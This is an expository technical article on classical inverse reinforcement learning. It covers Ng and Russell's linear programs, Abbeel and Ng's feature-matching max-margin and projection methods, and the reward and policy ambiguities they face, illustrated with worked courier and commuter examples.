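# Classical inverse reinforcement learning by feature matching and maximum entropy, and what it costs to compute

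## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out from an agent's observed behaviour which reward it is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a number for how good each situation is, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and in 2000 Andrew Ng and Russell published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They proposed using IRL to teach a machine a skill from an expert's example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes later applications, including helicopter aerobatics and the prediction of taxi routes.

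A reward function can be hard to write down, even for someone who performs the task well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb, a reluctance to change lanes too often, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither felt able to specify the weights of that trade-off. In practice, engineers tweak a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, but it is often much easier to supply a demonstration.

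### The forward problem and its inverse

The classical methods describe the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward R(s) for each state, a distribution over starting states, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π assigns each state either an action or a probability for each available action. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward.

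Take a courier at a depot. One road leads straight to a job that pays 4. Another leads to an empty lay-by, and one step beyond the lay-by is a job that pays 5. Either job ends the day. With γ = 0.9 the near job is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from the depot and the far job 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05, so the courier should drive on. (With γ = 0.7 the figures are 2.8 and 2.45, and the near job wins.)

In a large MDP nobody can list every route like this. Value iteration avoids the list. It keeps one number V(s) per state, starts them all at zero, and sweeps over the states repeatedly with the update

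V(s) ← R(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words: the reward here, plus the discounted value of the best available move. For the courier the sweeps go as follows.

| Sweep | Near job | Far job | Lay-by | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 |

After two sweeps, the near job still looks like the better choice from the depot, because the far job's reward of 5 has been carried back only as far as the lay-by. The third sweep corrects this, and a fourth changes nothing. The optimal policy takes the action that attains the maximum in each state. When transitions are random, the values converge gradually. If roadworks block the lay-by road one time in five, and the courier must then wait at the depot and choose again, the depot's value climbs through 3.6, 3.89 and 3.94 towards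 3.951. The program stops once the changes become negligible.

The forward problem is to find a good policy for a known reward. In the inverse problem, the learner is given the rest of the MDP but not the reward, along with demonstrations, which are paths through the states that an expert produced. Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward that best explains these demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to optimise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding".

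Behaviour cloning, the obvious alternative, fits a direct mapping from states to the expert's actions without inferring a reward. A learner that has inferred a reward can use it to plan, so it has a basis for choosing actions in states that the expert never visited.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A policy that imitates the demonstrations may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections it hasn't seen, while a learned reward that favors fast roads with few stop signs applies anywhere. Abbeel and Ng had earlier made the same argument using highway driving, where repeating the expert's trajectory fails because the traffic is different each time. They described reinforcement learning as founded on the presupposition that the reward is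 "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

The courier example shows the appeal of that argument and a gap in it. Suppose a diversion adds two steps between the lay-by and the far job, which is now worth only 0.9⁴ × 5 = 3.28 from the depot. A clone still heads for the lay-by, while a planner with the right reward switches to the near job. But an observer who has only watched the courier drive past the near job can conclude only that it pays at most 0.9 times as much as the far job. Rewards of 0 for the near job and 5 for the far one fit this as well as 4 and 5 do, but after the diversion they wrongly send the planner to the far job.

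Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a cloned policy is tied to the dynamics (the transition probabilities) of its training environment, whereas a reward can in principle transfer to other environments. However, demonstrations from a single MDP fix the reward only partly, and what they leave open depends on that MDP. The paper cites results showing that demonstrations under two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve this ambiguity if the expert randomises in the way that maximum-entropy models assume. A second road layout helps even for a courier who never randomises. The courier's switch to the near job after the diversion shows that this job pays at least 0.729 times as much as the far one, which gives the range its missing lower bound.

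Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to use drivers' demonstrations on a closed test track to learn a policy for city streets. Many rewards fit the track data, so they select one by convention, fixing the average one-step reward in each state under a chosen policy. If that convention is wrong about what the drivers want, the policy for the streets can be wrong too. Abbeel and Ng's argument therefore holds for the true reward, but not automatically for whichever reward an algorithm returns.

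### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A reward with a free number for every state has as many unknowns as there are states. Most classical methods cut this down by assuming a linear reward,

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

The features φ(s) are known numbers that describe a state, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The weights w are unknown. Abbeel and Ng keep every feature between 0 and 1 and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, so that no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value. The feature list alone determines how restrictive the linear form is. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, the linear form can represent every possible reward, but it no longer reduces the number of unknowns.

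The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted sums of the features along its paths,

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ],

with one entry per feature. Because the weights are constants, they come out of the expectation, and the value of a policy reduces to a single product:

value of π = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π).

To check this on the courier, let the first feature mark the near job and the second the far one. Taking the near job gives μ = (0.9, 0), and driving on gives μ = (0, 0.81). With w = (4, 5), the products w·μ are 3.6 and 4.05, the same as before.

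Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value under every linear reward on those features, including the expert's own. A learner that matches the expert's μ does as well as the expert under that reward, without knowing w. For this reason, Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer matching feature expectations as one way to define "similar behaviour". The guarantee no longer holds if the expert's reward depends on something missing from the features. The expert's μ is relatively easy to estimate, by summing the discounted features along each demonstrated path and averaging over the paths.

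Most classical methods use μ in a loop. They start with an initial reward, solve the forward problem for it, compare the resulting feature expectations with the expert's, and adjust the reward.

Suppose the expert courier drives on to the far job and the first guess at the weights is (5, 4). Under that guess the near job is worth 4.5 and the far one 3.24, so the computed policy takes the near job and has feature expectations μ = (0.9, 0). The expert's are (0, 0.81). Subtracting the learner's from the expert's gives (−0.9, 0.81), which means the learner has too much of the near job and too little of the far one. The simplest correction adds this difference to the weights, which gives (4.1, 4.81). Now the near job is worth 3.69 and the far one 3.90, so the policy chooses the far job, its feature expectations match the expert's, and the loop stops.

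The methods differ mainly in how they make the correction. The repeated correction is the outer loop, and the forward problem inside each correction is the inner loop. In their grid experiments, Abbeel and Ng ran value iteration, an exact solver, at every correction. For the courier, value iteration takes a few sweeps over four states. The road network in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) has more than 300,000 states, and there the inner loop makes IRL computationally demanding.

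### Two ambiguities

The loop above stopped at (4.1, 4.81) although the jobs paid 4 and 5. More demonstrations on the same roads would not have moved it closer, however many there were, because many rewards make the same policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace this observation to Russell's 1998 paper and stress that it holds even for an observer with perfect information about the optimal behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behaviour.

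Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer point out that multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes the optimal policy, and neither does potential shaping, which adds reward for entering a state and subtracts the same amount, after discounting, for leaving it. The differences that spoil transfer are those that do change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

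The second ambiguity is in behaviour, because many policies share the same feature expectations. Osa and colleagues note this in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). Knowing the expert's exact weights would not remove the ambiguity, since all the matching policies have the same value w·μ. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) gives an example in which a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model can match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip circling the interstate for 136 miles and crossing all 12 bridges. This model matches the feature expectations but is useless for predicting where the driver will go tomorrow.

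Ng and Russell addressed the first ambiguity by using linear programs to choose among the rewards. Abbeel and Ng designed their max-margin and projection methods to match μ, with no guarantee of recovering the reward. Ziebart and colleagues addressed the second ambiguity with the maximum-entropy principle, choosing the most evenly spread of the matching distributions over paths.

### Four routes to work

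The second ambiguity is easy to measure for a commuter with four routes to work. The two features are whether a trip crosses the bridge and whether it uses the motorway. Route A crosses only the bridge, (1, 0); route B uses only the motorway, (0, 1); route C does neither, (0, 0); and route D does both, (1, 1). Each trip counts once, without discounting. Half of the observed trips cross the bridge and 30% use the motorway, so the expert's μ is (0.5, 0.3).

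If D's share of the trips is d, then A's share must be 0.5 − d, because the bridge trips are those on A and D. The motorway trips are those on B and D, so B's share is 0.3 − d. C's share is the remaining 0.2 + d. No share can be negative, and B's reaches zero first as d increases, so d can be anything from 0 to 0.3.

| Share of D | A | B | C | Bridge | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
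| 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Every row has the same value under every linear reward. For example, if the reward is −2 for a bridge crossing and 1 for using the motorway, each row scores −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = −0.7. But the rows lead to very different predictions. If both the bridge and the motorway close one morning, 20% of trips can go ahead unchanged in the first row and 50% in the last. A record of the route taken each day would determine d, but a method that works only through μ discards that record. There is good reason to discard it in a real network, which has far more possible routes than recorded trips.

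The first ambiguity also appears here. For any weights other than (0, 0), either one route is best or two routes tie. For example, weights of (1, −1) favour A alone, and weights of (1, 0) make A and D tie. In both cases, optimal behaviour has at least one share, bridge or motorway, of exactly 0 or 1, but the commuter's shares are 0.5 and 0.3. The only linear reward that makes the observed pattern optimal is therefore zero for every route. A loop that responds to each guess at the weights with a single best route will jump between A, B, C and D and never reach (0.5, 0.3). To match those shares, a method has to choose randomly among several policies or drop the assumption that the commuter always takes the best route.

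## When the whole policy is known

Inverse reinforcement learning is easiest when the observer knows what the expert would do in every state, including states that no demonstration reached. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with this case. Ng and Russell assume that the expert's policy is optimal and always picks the same action in a given state, which lets them characterise exactly the rewards that explain the policy.

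### The condition for optimality

The actions in each state can be numbered in any order, so let a₁ be the expert's action in every state. (*Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the same result without relabelling.) Let P_a be the transition matrix for action a, where row i lists the probability of landing in each state after taking a in state i. The column vectors R and V list each state's reward and its value under the expert's policy, respectively.

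A state's value is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

V = R + γP_a₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, and its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j for an expert who starts in state i. Multiplying these visits by the rewards gives the values.

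For the policy to be optimal, a₁ must lead to next states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action leads to. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this from the Bellman equation: the reward of the current state drops out of the comparison, because the agent collects it whichever action it takes. What remains is P_a₁V ≥ P_aV. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition,

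(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Row i compares always taking a₁ with taking a once in state i and a₁ from then on. Checking these single departures is enough because a policy that no single departure can improve is optimal.

In a two-state example, a₁ leads to state 2 from either state and a₂ leads to state 1. With γ = 0.9, an expert who always takes a₁ and starts in state 1 visits it once, then makes 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to state 2. An expert who starts in state 2 makes 10 discounted visits there. So V₁ = R₁ + 9R₂ and V₂ = 10R₂. In both states the condition is V₂ ≥ V₁, which reduces to R₂ ≥ R₁. Any other γ gives the same inequality.

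So an observer who knows this policy perfectly learns only that the reward in state 2 is at least as high as in state 1. Rewards of (0, 1), (−5, 100), (3, 3) and (0, 0) all satisfy the condition. The zero reward satisfies it in every MDP, since it makes the left side zero. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that any constant reward does too. If all states have the same reward, it doesn't matter where the agent goes.

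Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to distinguish three possible outcomes. Each inequality cuts the space of rewards in half with a flat boundary through the origin, and the acceptable rewards lie on the right side of every boundary. The first outcome is described as no nonzero reward being acceptable, but constant rewards always are, so it can only mean that no others are. In the second, some nonzero rewards are acceptable, but the policy always ties with an alternative somewhere. In the third, infinitely many rewards make the policy strictly best.

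Some simple policies are optimal only if every state has the same reward. Suppose an agent always switches between two states although it could stay in either. Leaving state 1 is optimal only if state 2 is at least as good, and leaving state 2 is optimal only if state 1 is at least as good, so the two states must have the same reward.

### Picking one reward with a linear program

To choose among the acceptable rewards, Ng and Russell solve an optimisation problem:

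maximise Σᵢ minₐ [(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R]ᵢ − λ Σᵢ |Rᵢ|,

subject to the optimality condition and to −Rmax ≤ Rᵢ ≤ Rmax in every state. The minimum runs over the actions other than a₁, so the first sum adds up, state by state, the gap between the expert's action and the second-best one. The bound Rmax is necessary because doubling the reward doubles every gap, and without a limit there would be no maximum. The last term charges λ for each unit of reward, positive or negative, which tends to leave many states with a reward of exactly zero.

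The gaps and the constraints are both linear in R, so an ordinary linear-programming solver can handle them. Zhu and colleagues count 2mk inequalities for a problem with m states and k actions. The observer inverts one matrix and never solves a forward problem, because the expert has already supplied the optimal policy.

In the two-state example both gaps equal R₂ − R₁, so the program maximises 2(R₂ − R₁) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|). Each unit by which R₂ rises above zero, or R₁ falls below it, changes this objective by 2 − λ. The program therefore returns (−Rmax, Rmax) when λ is below 2 and (0, 0) when λ is above 2, although the expert's behaviour is the same in both cases.

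Adding a third state shows what the penalty does between these extremes. Suppose a₁ leads to state 3 from everywhere, a₂ to state 1 and a₃ to state 2. The gap in each of the three states is then R₃ minus the larger of R₁ and R₂. Raising R₃ by one unit adds 3 to the sum of the gaps and λ to the penalty. Lowering R₁ alone adds nothing to the sum, while lowering R₁ and R₂ by one unit each adds 3 to the sum and 2λ to the penalty.

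| λ | Reward returned |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | (−Rmax, −Rmax, Rmax) |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | (0, 0, Rmax) |
| Above 3 | (0, 0, 0) |

Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has such a cut-off, above which the answer is zero. Their formula gives a cut-off of 2 for the two-state example and 3 here. They search for a λ just below the cut-off and treat the resulting reward, here (0, 0, Rmax), as the simplest that fits.

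The expert's behaviour is no better evidence for that reward than for the one in the row above it. Every row of the table also gives states 1 and 2 the same reward, although the behaviour doesn't show whether the expert prefers one to the other. If state 3 became unreachable, a planner using any of these rewards would be indifferent between the other two states, even if the expert had a strong preference.

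The margin and the penalty are therefore preferences that Ng and Russell added. In their abstract, they call them "natural heuristics", and Komanduru and Honorio describe them as choices made to get a unique solution. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* adds that Ng and Russell allowed for other useful heuristics. The bound on rewards also affects the result. If the observer knows that rewards cannot be negative and sets the lower limit to zero, the two-state program returns (0, Rmax) for small λ.

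Komanduru and Honorio minimise the total size of the reward while requiring every gap to be at least 1. This rules out the zero reward without a λ, but (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−½, ½) tie in the two-state example. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relaxes the requirement with a slack variable for each state and alternative action, which makes up any shortfall below 1, so the method can handle an expert who is sometimes wrong.

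All these programs take the transition probabilities as given. If the observer has estimated them from data, the recovered reward may make the policy optimal under the estimates but not under the true probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio prove that, for their own program, a number of samples proportional to n² log(nk)/β² is enough to avoid this with high probability, where n is the number of states, k is the number of actions and β is the smallest gap when the reward's total size is 1. Their full formula can greatly overestimate the number needed. For the two-state example with γ = 0.9, where each state comes up half the time, it gives about 27 million samples for 95% confidence, although the transitions are deterministic and a few observations would reveal them.

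Ng and Russell tested the program on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one, which ends the journey and is the only square with a reward. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The program has 2 × 25 × 4 = 200 inequalities. Shaz-5 re-implemented this test in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments* and recovered a reward close to the true one.

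In a larger test, Zhu and colleagues used a 16 × 16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. Their solver took 1.65 seconds, while they say other IRL methods take minutes on a grid of similar size. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, compared with about 0 for a random reward. Its optimal policy matched the expert's in 94% of states. The program requires the expert's action to be at least tied for best in every state, so the other 6% are probably ties that the planner broke differently.

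The speed depends on having a complete and consistent policy. Zhu and colleagues also simulated a snake on a 48 × 48 grid that chases one reward at a time, with a new one appearing at random after each catch. Over a whole recording the snake's moves are inconsistent, much like the shuttling agent's, and the program is likely to return zero. They got around this by marking each catch themselves, cutting the recording there, and fitting a separate reward to each piece, using only the states visited in it.

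### Features and sampled states

A car with a continuous position and speed has infinitely many states, so its rewards can't be listed in a table. Ng and Russell's second algorithm instead uses a linear reward, w·φ(s), and still assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. The value of the expert's policy is then linear in the weights w, so the observer can compute it once for each feature, treating that feature as the entire reward. The difference in value between any two actions is then a sum of known numbers weighted by w.

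There is still one condition for each of infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks only a finite sample of them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) instead uses an infinite-matrix version of the condition that works on the coefficients of basis functions. The features may also be too limited to make the expert optimal everywhere unless all the weights are zero. The algorithm therefore turns the strict condition into a penalty, in which a negative gap counts double, as Martin describes it in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The weights are bounded, as the rewards were before.

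Doubling discourages violations but does not rule them out. Gaps of 3 and −1 in two sampled states score 3 − 2 = 1, while gaps of 0.5 and 0.4 score 0.9. The program therefore selects the first pair, even though it makes the expert's action wrong in one of the states.

Ng and Russell tried this algorithm on the mountain-car task, in which a car must reach the top of a hill in as few steps as possible. The true reward is −1 per step until it gets there. They modelled the reward as a function of position alone, built from 26 evenly spaced Gaussian bumps. According to *IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, they divided position and speed into 120 × 120 cells and evaluated the program on 5,000 states. With three actions, this gives about 20,000 inequalities for 26 unknown weights. The first algorithm would have needed 86,400 inequalities for the same 14,400 cells, and would have had to invert a matrix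 with 207 million entries. In Shaz-5's version of the experiment, the recovered reward captured the structure of the true one.

### When only paths are known

Usually nobody can write down the expert's whole policy, and the observer has only recorded paths to work from. For this case, the third algorithm estimates the feature expectations μ from paths, as Zhao explains in *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022), and compares policies by their value from the starting state, w·μ.

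Without the policy, the observer can no longer test single departures from it in every state. The alternative is to compare the expert with other complete policies, but even the 5 × 5 grid has 4²⁵ of them, more than 10¹⁵, if each square allows four moves. The algorithm builds up a short list instead:

1. Put a random policy on the list.
2. Estimate μ for the expert from the recorded paths, and for each listed policy from simulated ones.
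3. Solve a linear program for bounded weights that maximise the expert's lead in value, summed over the listed policies, with negative leads again counting double.
4. Solve the forward problem for these weights, add the resulting policy to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 finds the policy that does best under the current guess, which is the hardest one for the expert to beat. If it beats the expert, the next linear program must account for it. The Gradient describes the procedure as stopping after a large number of rounds. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) gives pseudocode for a general family of such methods, all of which solve the forward problem in every round. Later classical methods inherited this loop.

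Suppose the first listed policy for the previous section's courier takes the near job, so its μ is (0.9, 0), while the expert's is (0, 0.81). With weights limited to between −1 and 1, the program maximises −0.9w₁ + 0.81w₂ and returns (−1, 1). Under these weights the far job is worth 0.81 and the near one −0.9, so the forward solve sends the courier to the far job, copying the expert's behaviour after one round. But the recovered reward makes the near job a loss, when it really pays 4. After the two-step diversion, a courier following this reward would still go to the far job, the same mistake that rewards of 0 and 5 led to.

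Ng and Russell tested the third algorithm on a continuous version of the grid, a unit square in which each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, with some noise added. The true reward is 1 in the corner where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. Shaz-5 reports reasonable solutions with two-dimensional Gaussian bumps as features.

The table compares what the three algorithms require, for m states, k actions, d features and N sampled states. All three also need the discount factor.

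| Algorithm | What the observer must have | Inequalities in the program | Forward problems to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The whole policy and the transition probabilities | 2mk | None |
| Second | The whole policy, the features, and the transition probabilities or a simulator | 2N(k − 1) + 2d | None |
| Third | Recorded paths, the features and a simulator | 2n + 2d in round n | One per round |

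The third algorithm has by far the smallest linear program, and its size doesn't depend on the number of states. The computation has shifted to solving the forward problems, which do grow with the number of states. A lecturer at Brown University (2024) judged the algorithm not very practical or efficient, but an important first step. Four years after it appeared, Abbeel and Ng kept its loop but aimed to match the expert's performance instead of recovering the reward.

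## Matching an expert's feature expectations

The method of Abbeel and Ng rests on the fact that a policy with nearly the expert's feature expectations also has nearly the expert's value. Let μ_E stand for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose those of a policy π lie within a distance ε of them. Then for any weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

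where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. The first inequality holds because a product w·x is never larger than the two lengths multiplied together, and the second because such a w has length at most 1. So the learner's value is within ε of the expert's under the true reward, whatever the true weights are. Gammelli and colleagues, who still teach the method in their 2026 textbook, ask for this closeness from every starting state. Abbeel and Ng ask for it only on average over the starting states.

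### The procedure

The procedure below requires the features, some recorded paths, a tolerance ε, and either the transition probabilities or a simulator.

1. Estimate μ_E from the recorded paths.
2. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectations, and start a list with it.
3. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, that make the expert's smallest lead over the listed policies as large as possible. This smallest lead is the margin.
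4. If the margin is at most ε, stop.
5. Otherwise solve the forward problem for the reward w·φ(s), add the resulting policy and its feature expectations to the list, and go back to step 3.

The discounted sum for each path has infinitely many terms, so the learner cuts the path off after H steps. This omits at most γᴴ/(1−γ) from any feature's total, and an H of at least log(ε(1−γ))/log γ keeps the error within ε. With γ = 0.99, a feature's total can be at most 100, and keeping the error within 1 requires 459 steps.

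Step 5 contains the inner loop. According to Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, the two computationally demanding operations in each round are finding an optimal policy for the current reward and computing that policy's feature expectations. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) reports that these operations make the method quite slow for large MDPs.

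### Choosing the weights with a quadratic program

Step 3 is an optimisation problem in w and the margin r:

maximise r subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μⱼ + r for every listed policy j, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1.

Ng and Russell's third algorithm also looks for weights that put the expert ahead, but it adds up the leads, so a large lead over one policy can make up for a deficit against another. The method here maximizes the smallest lead instead. Because the limit on the length of w involves the squares of the weights, the learner needs a quadratic-program solver rather than a linear one. Geometrically, the margin is the distance from μ_E to the nearest point that some mixture of the listed policies can reach.

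In the four-route commuter example, the expert's bridge and motorway shares are 0.5 and 0.3. If the list holds route C, at (0, 0), and route D, at (1, 1), mixtures of the two lie on the line between them. The nearest point on that line to the expert is (0.4, 0.4), which is 0.141 away. The best w points from (0.4, 0.4) towards the expert, so it is (0.707, −0.707). With these weights, C and D both score 0 and the expert scores 0.141. Turning w in either direction would reduce the expert's lead over one of the two routes.

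A support vector machine solves the same problem. This classifier separates two groups of points with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If the learner labels the expert's feature expectations +1 and those of the listed policies −1, w is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, and ordinary support-vector software will find it. Abbeel and Ng call this version the max-margin method.

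### The projection update

Their projection method needs no such solver during the loop. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, which starts as those of the first policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Set w = μ_E − μ̄.
2. Solve the forward problem for w·φ(s) and compute the new policy's feature expectations, μ_new.
3. Set α = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖².
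4. Replace μ̄ with μ̄ + α(μ_new − μ̄).

The last two steps move μ̄ along the straight line towards the new policy's feature expectations and stop at the point nearest to μ_E. The loop ends once ‖μ_E − μ̄‖ is at most ε. The weights no longer have length 1, but rescaling a reward doesn't change which policy is optimal.

In the original version, the learner finds the mixture by solving one quadratic program at the end. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, avoid this step by updating the mixture each time they add a policy. They give the new policy a share of α and multiply every earlier share by 1 − α. They also show that the projection method is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm (1956), which minimises a convex function over a region by repeatedly solving a linear problem, in this case the forward problem.

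The shares make sense only if α lies between 0 and 1. This always holds when μ_E is exact, but an estimate from a few paths may be a point that no policy can reach. Suppose there is one feature, every policy's expectation for it lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the estimate for the expert happens to be 0.95. Starting from 0.1, the forward solve returns the policy at 0.9, and the formula gives α = 1.06, so the first policy's share would be −6%. Zahavy and colleagues cut α back to 1 when this happens. The distance then stays at 0.05, so if ε is below 0.05, the program also needs a limit on the number of rounds.

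### Two runs on the commuter's routes

The commuter's forward problem is trivial because the learner only has to score four routes. Route A crosses the bridge, B uses the motorway, C does neither and D does both. The projection method proceeds as follows, with C as the first policy.

| Round | Weights w | Best route | α | New μ̄ | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | (0, 0) | 0.583 |
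| 1 | (0.5, 0.3) | D | 0.400 | (0.400, 0.400) | 0.141 |
| 2 | (0.1, −0.1) | A | 0.192 | (0.515, 0.323) | 0.028 |
| 3 | (−0.015, −0.023) | C | 0.042 | (0.494, 0.310) | 0.011 |

In the second round, A scores 0.1, C and D score 0, and B scores −0.1. The point 19.2% of the way along the line from (0.4, 0.4) to A is only 0.028 from the expert.

The distance starts at 0.860 when B is the first policy. Choosing A in the first round reduces it to 0.141, and choosing C in the second reduces it to 0.028. The two mixtures match the commuter's totals about equally well but contain very different routes.

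| First policy | Rounds | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 18.4% | 0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |
| B | 2 | 48.5% | 32.3% | 19.2% | 0% |

In both runs, further rounds alternate between A and C and never add the missing route. The first run settles at 30% for D and the second at 0%, the two ends of the range that the commuter's totals allow. Starting from A gives the same result as starting from B, and starting from D gives the same result as starting from C.

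Both mixtures match the expert's feature expectations, and the arbitrary choice of a first policy determined which one the method returned. With the bridge and the motorway both closed, the first mixture predicts that 51% of trips can go ahead unchanged, and the second predicts 19%. Ziebart and colleagues criticise the method because it has no rule for choosing among the mixtures that match.

The max-margin method has the same weakness. Starting from route C, it also picks D and then A. A mixture of 20% A, 50% C and 30% D then matches the expert exactly, so the margin is zero and the loop stops. Starting from B, it stops just as quickly, with a mixture of 50% A, 30% B and 20% C.

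### A list of policies instead of one

When the loop stops, the learner has a list of policies, none of which has to resemble the expert. In the commuter example, each policy on the list takes the same route every day, although the commuter varied routes.

The policies in the list can be mixed, with a second quadratic program finding the mixing probabilities that bring the mixture's feature expectations closest to μ_E. The agent then draws one policy at random at the start of each path and follows it to the end. Drawing again at every step can produce different behavior. Suppose an expert starts in the middle of a corridor and leaves by each exit half of the time. An agent that draws "always left" or "always right" at the start reproduces this, while one that draws again at every step wanders around the middle. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* shows how to convert any mixture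 into a single policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. In the corridor, that policy would turn left or right with equal probability at the starting square and then keep going in the same direction.

The other way is to let a person choose one of the listed policies. When the margin is at most ε, for every possible w at least one of them comes within ε of the expert's value or beats it, because the best policy in a mixture is at least as good as the mixture's average. Which policy that is depends on the true weights, which are unknown. In the commuter example, it is A or D if the commuter likes bridges and C if the commuter dislikes them. Abbeel and Ng therefore suggest that the agent's designer test the policies and pick one that performs acceptably. With k features, the designer has to test at most k + 1 policies, which is three for the commuter and 65 for a problem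 with 64 features.

### What the weights mean

Each w points from the current mixture's feature expectations to the expert's, so it shows which features the mixture still has too much or too little of. The last w therefore can't be read as the expert's reward. In the run from C, the weight on the bridge was positive in the first two rounds and negative in the third, and it would be positive again in a fourth, although the commuter's taste for bridges did not change. As the match improves, w shrinks towards zero, which is also the only linear reward that makes this commuter's behaviour optimal.

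In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano interprets w as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy found so far. The forward solve looks for a policy that the classifier would label as the expert. In his example of how this can fail, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner is unable to do. Collecting stars is then the strongest evidence that a player is human, so w gives it a high reward. The learner may keep trying to collect stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the learner can find the best policy for every reward.

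If the weights only guide the search for a policy, a method can omit them. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) updates the policy directly to match its features to the expert's, without using an explicit reward.

### How many rounds the loop needs

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem puts a limit on the number of rounds. Both methods reach a margin of at most ε within a number of rounds of order

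k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ).

The proof rests on a right-angled triangle. Let r be the distance from the current mixture to the expert, and draw a wall through the expert's point at right angles to w. The forward solve returns the policy that goes furthest in the direction of w. Some policy or mixture reaches the expert's own point, so the new policy must lie on the wall or beyond it. In the worst case it lies exactly on the wall, at some distance D from the expert. The mixture, the expert and the new policy are then the corners of a triangle with its right angle at the expert, and the projection moves the mixture to the point of the longest side nearest to that corner. The new distance is

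r · D / √(r² + D²),

which is always less than r. If the new policy lies beyond the wall, the distance is no greater than this. The max-margin method considers all mixtures of the listed policies, which include every point on that longest side, so the same limit applies to it.

With k features between 0 and 1, D is at most √k/(1−γ). While r is above ε, each round therefore shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor. The theorem follows from counting how many such rounds it takes to get from the largest possible distance down to ε.

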